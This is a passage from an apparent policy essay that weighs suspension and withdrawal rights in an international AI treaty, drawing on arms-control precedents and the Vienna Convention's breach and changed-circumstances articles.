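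The stronger argument for keeping a right to suspend is that a state may refuse to join a treaty it cannot loosen, and a state outside the treaty has no limits and no inspectors. Suppose a strict treaty led one capable state to stay out and develop frontier AI for ten years, with a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of catastrophe over the decade would be 18.3%. If a suspension clause instead persuaded the state to join, with a 20% chance that it would later suspend the limit for one year, the chance of catastrophe from that suspension would be only 0.4%. On these invented figures, the clause would make everyone safer if it reduced the chance of refusal by more than about two percentage points.

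The calculation ignores the possibility that suspension would spread to other members, and its result depends on which state might refuse to join. Few governments could develop frontier AI alone for ten years. As an advantaged party, the United States would have no use for a right to suspend over missed payments. China would be more likely to care whether the Americans kept their limits than whether a payment arrived. A state without chips could stay out for years without adding much danger. So the states most likely to insist on a payment-linked right are mostly those whose absence would matter least at first. If one of them became capable later, the members could offer it new terms.

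Unconditional bans have also attracted large memberships. The chemical convention has 193 members, partly because it restricts their trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and a share in AI's benefits as the most promising inducements to join an AI treaty. But most states gave up very little by joining the chemical convention, since they neither had chemical weapons nor wanted them. Governments would give up much more by forgoing an industry they expect to transform their economies.

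Finally, a state that wants to resume a restricted activity can leave the treaty. A suspension clause might be safer than withdrawal, since the suspending state would remain a member, still admit inspectors and have an agreed way back. Ukraine's case gives this argument some support. The mine-ban convention has no suspension clause, and a withdrawal would not have taken effect during the war, but Ukraine stopped complying anyway. If the convention had allowed supervised suspension, members might have required Ukraine to record every minefield and resume its duties when the fighting ended.

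The reply is that leaving would require twelve months' notice, which other governments could use to negotiate, pay or prepare. The notice would also test a government's claim that its people's safety left it no choice, because a government that was merely angry about a late payment would have a year to calm down. That advantage disappears if the government ignores the notice period, as one with enough chips could. The notice period restrains governments that care about their reputation, and Finke thinks reputation would be the main reason for great powers to comply.

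These arguments are stronger for some duties than for others. The weaker state's need for leverage is a good reason to let it suspend low-risk duties. But suspending the ban on the largest training runs, or the inspections that support it, would endanger everyone, and most of the states that would gain leverage have better remedies available, provided they secure them before signing.

### What an unconditional core would have to exclude

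Drafters who want some duties to be beyond suspension would need to state in the treaty that no breach by another party, including a failure to pay, releases anyone from those duties. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows suspension for material breach, does not override such a provision. The drafters would also have to exclude countermeasures, which the law of state responsibility permits separately, and reservations like those France and Britain attached to the Geneva Protocol, which ended their obligations toward any enemy that violated it.

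Article 62 needs different handling because it concerns changes the parties did not foresee. Drafters could list the events they do foresee, such as a missed payment, a war, a rival's breach or an outsider's new data centre, and state what each party may do if one happens. The Mine Ban Convention did this for war. Ukraine invoked Article 62 anyway, but the convention's clause on war made its argument much easier for other members to reject.

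The same provisions would have to bind the advantaged parties. The members would also need someone other than the two leading powers to decide whether a party had broken the core limits.
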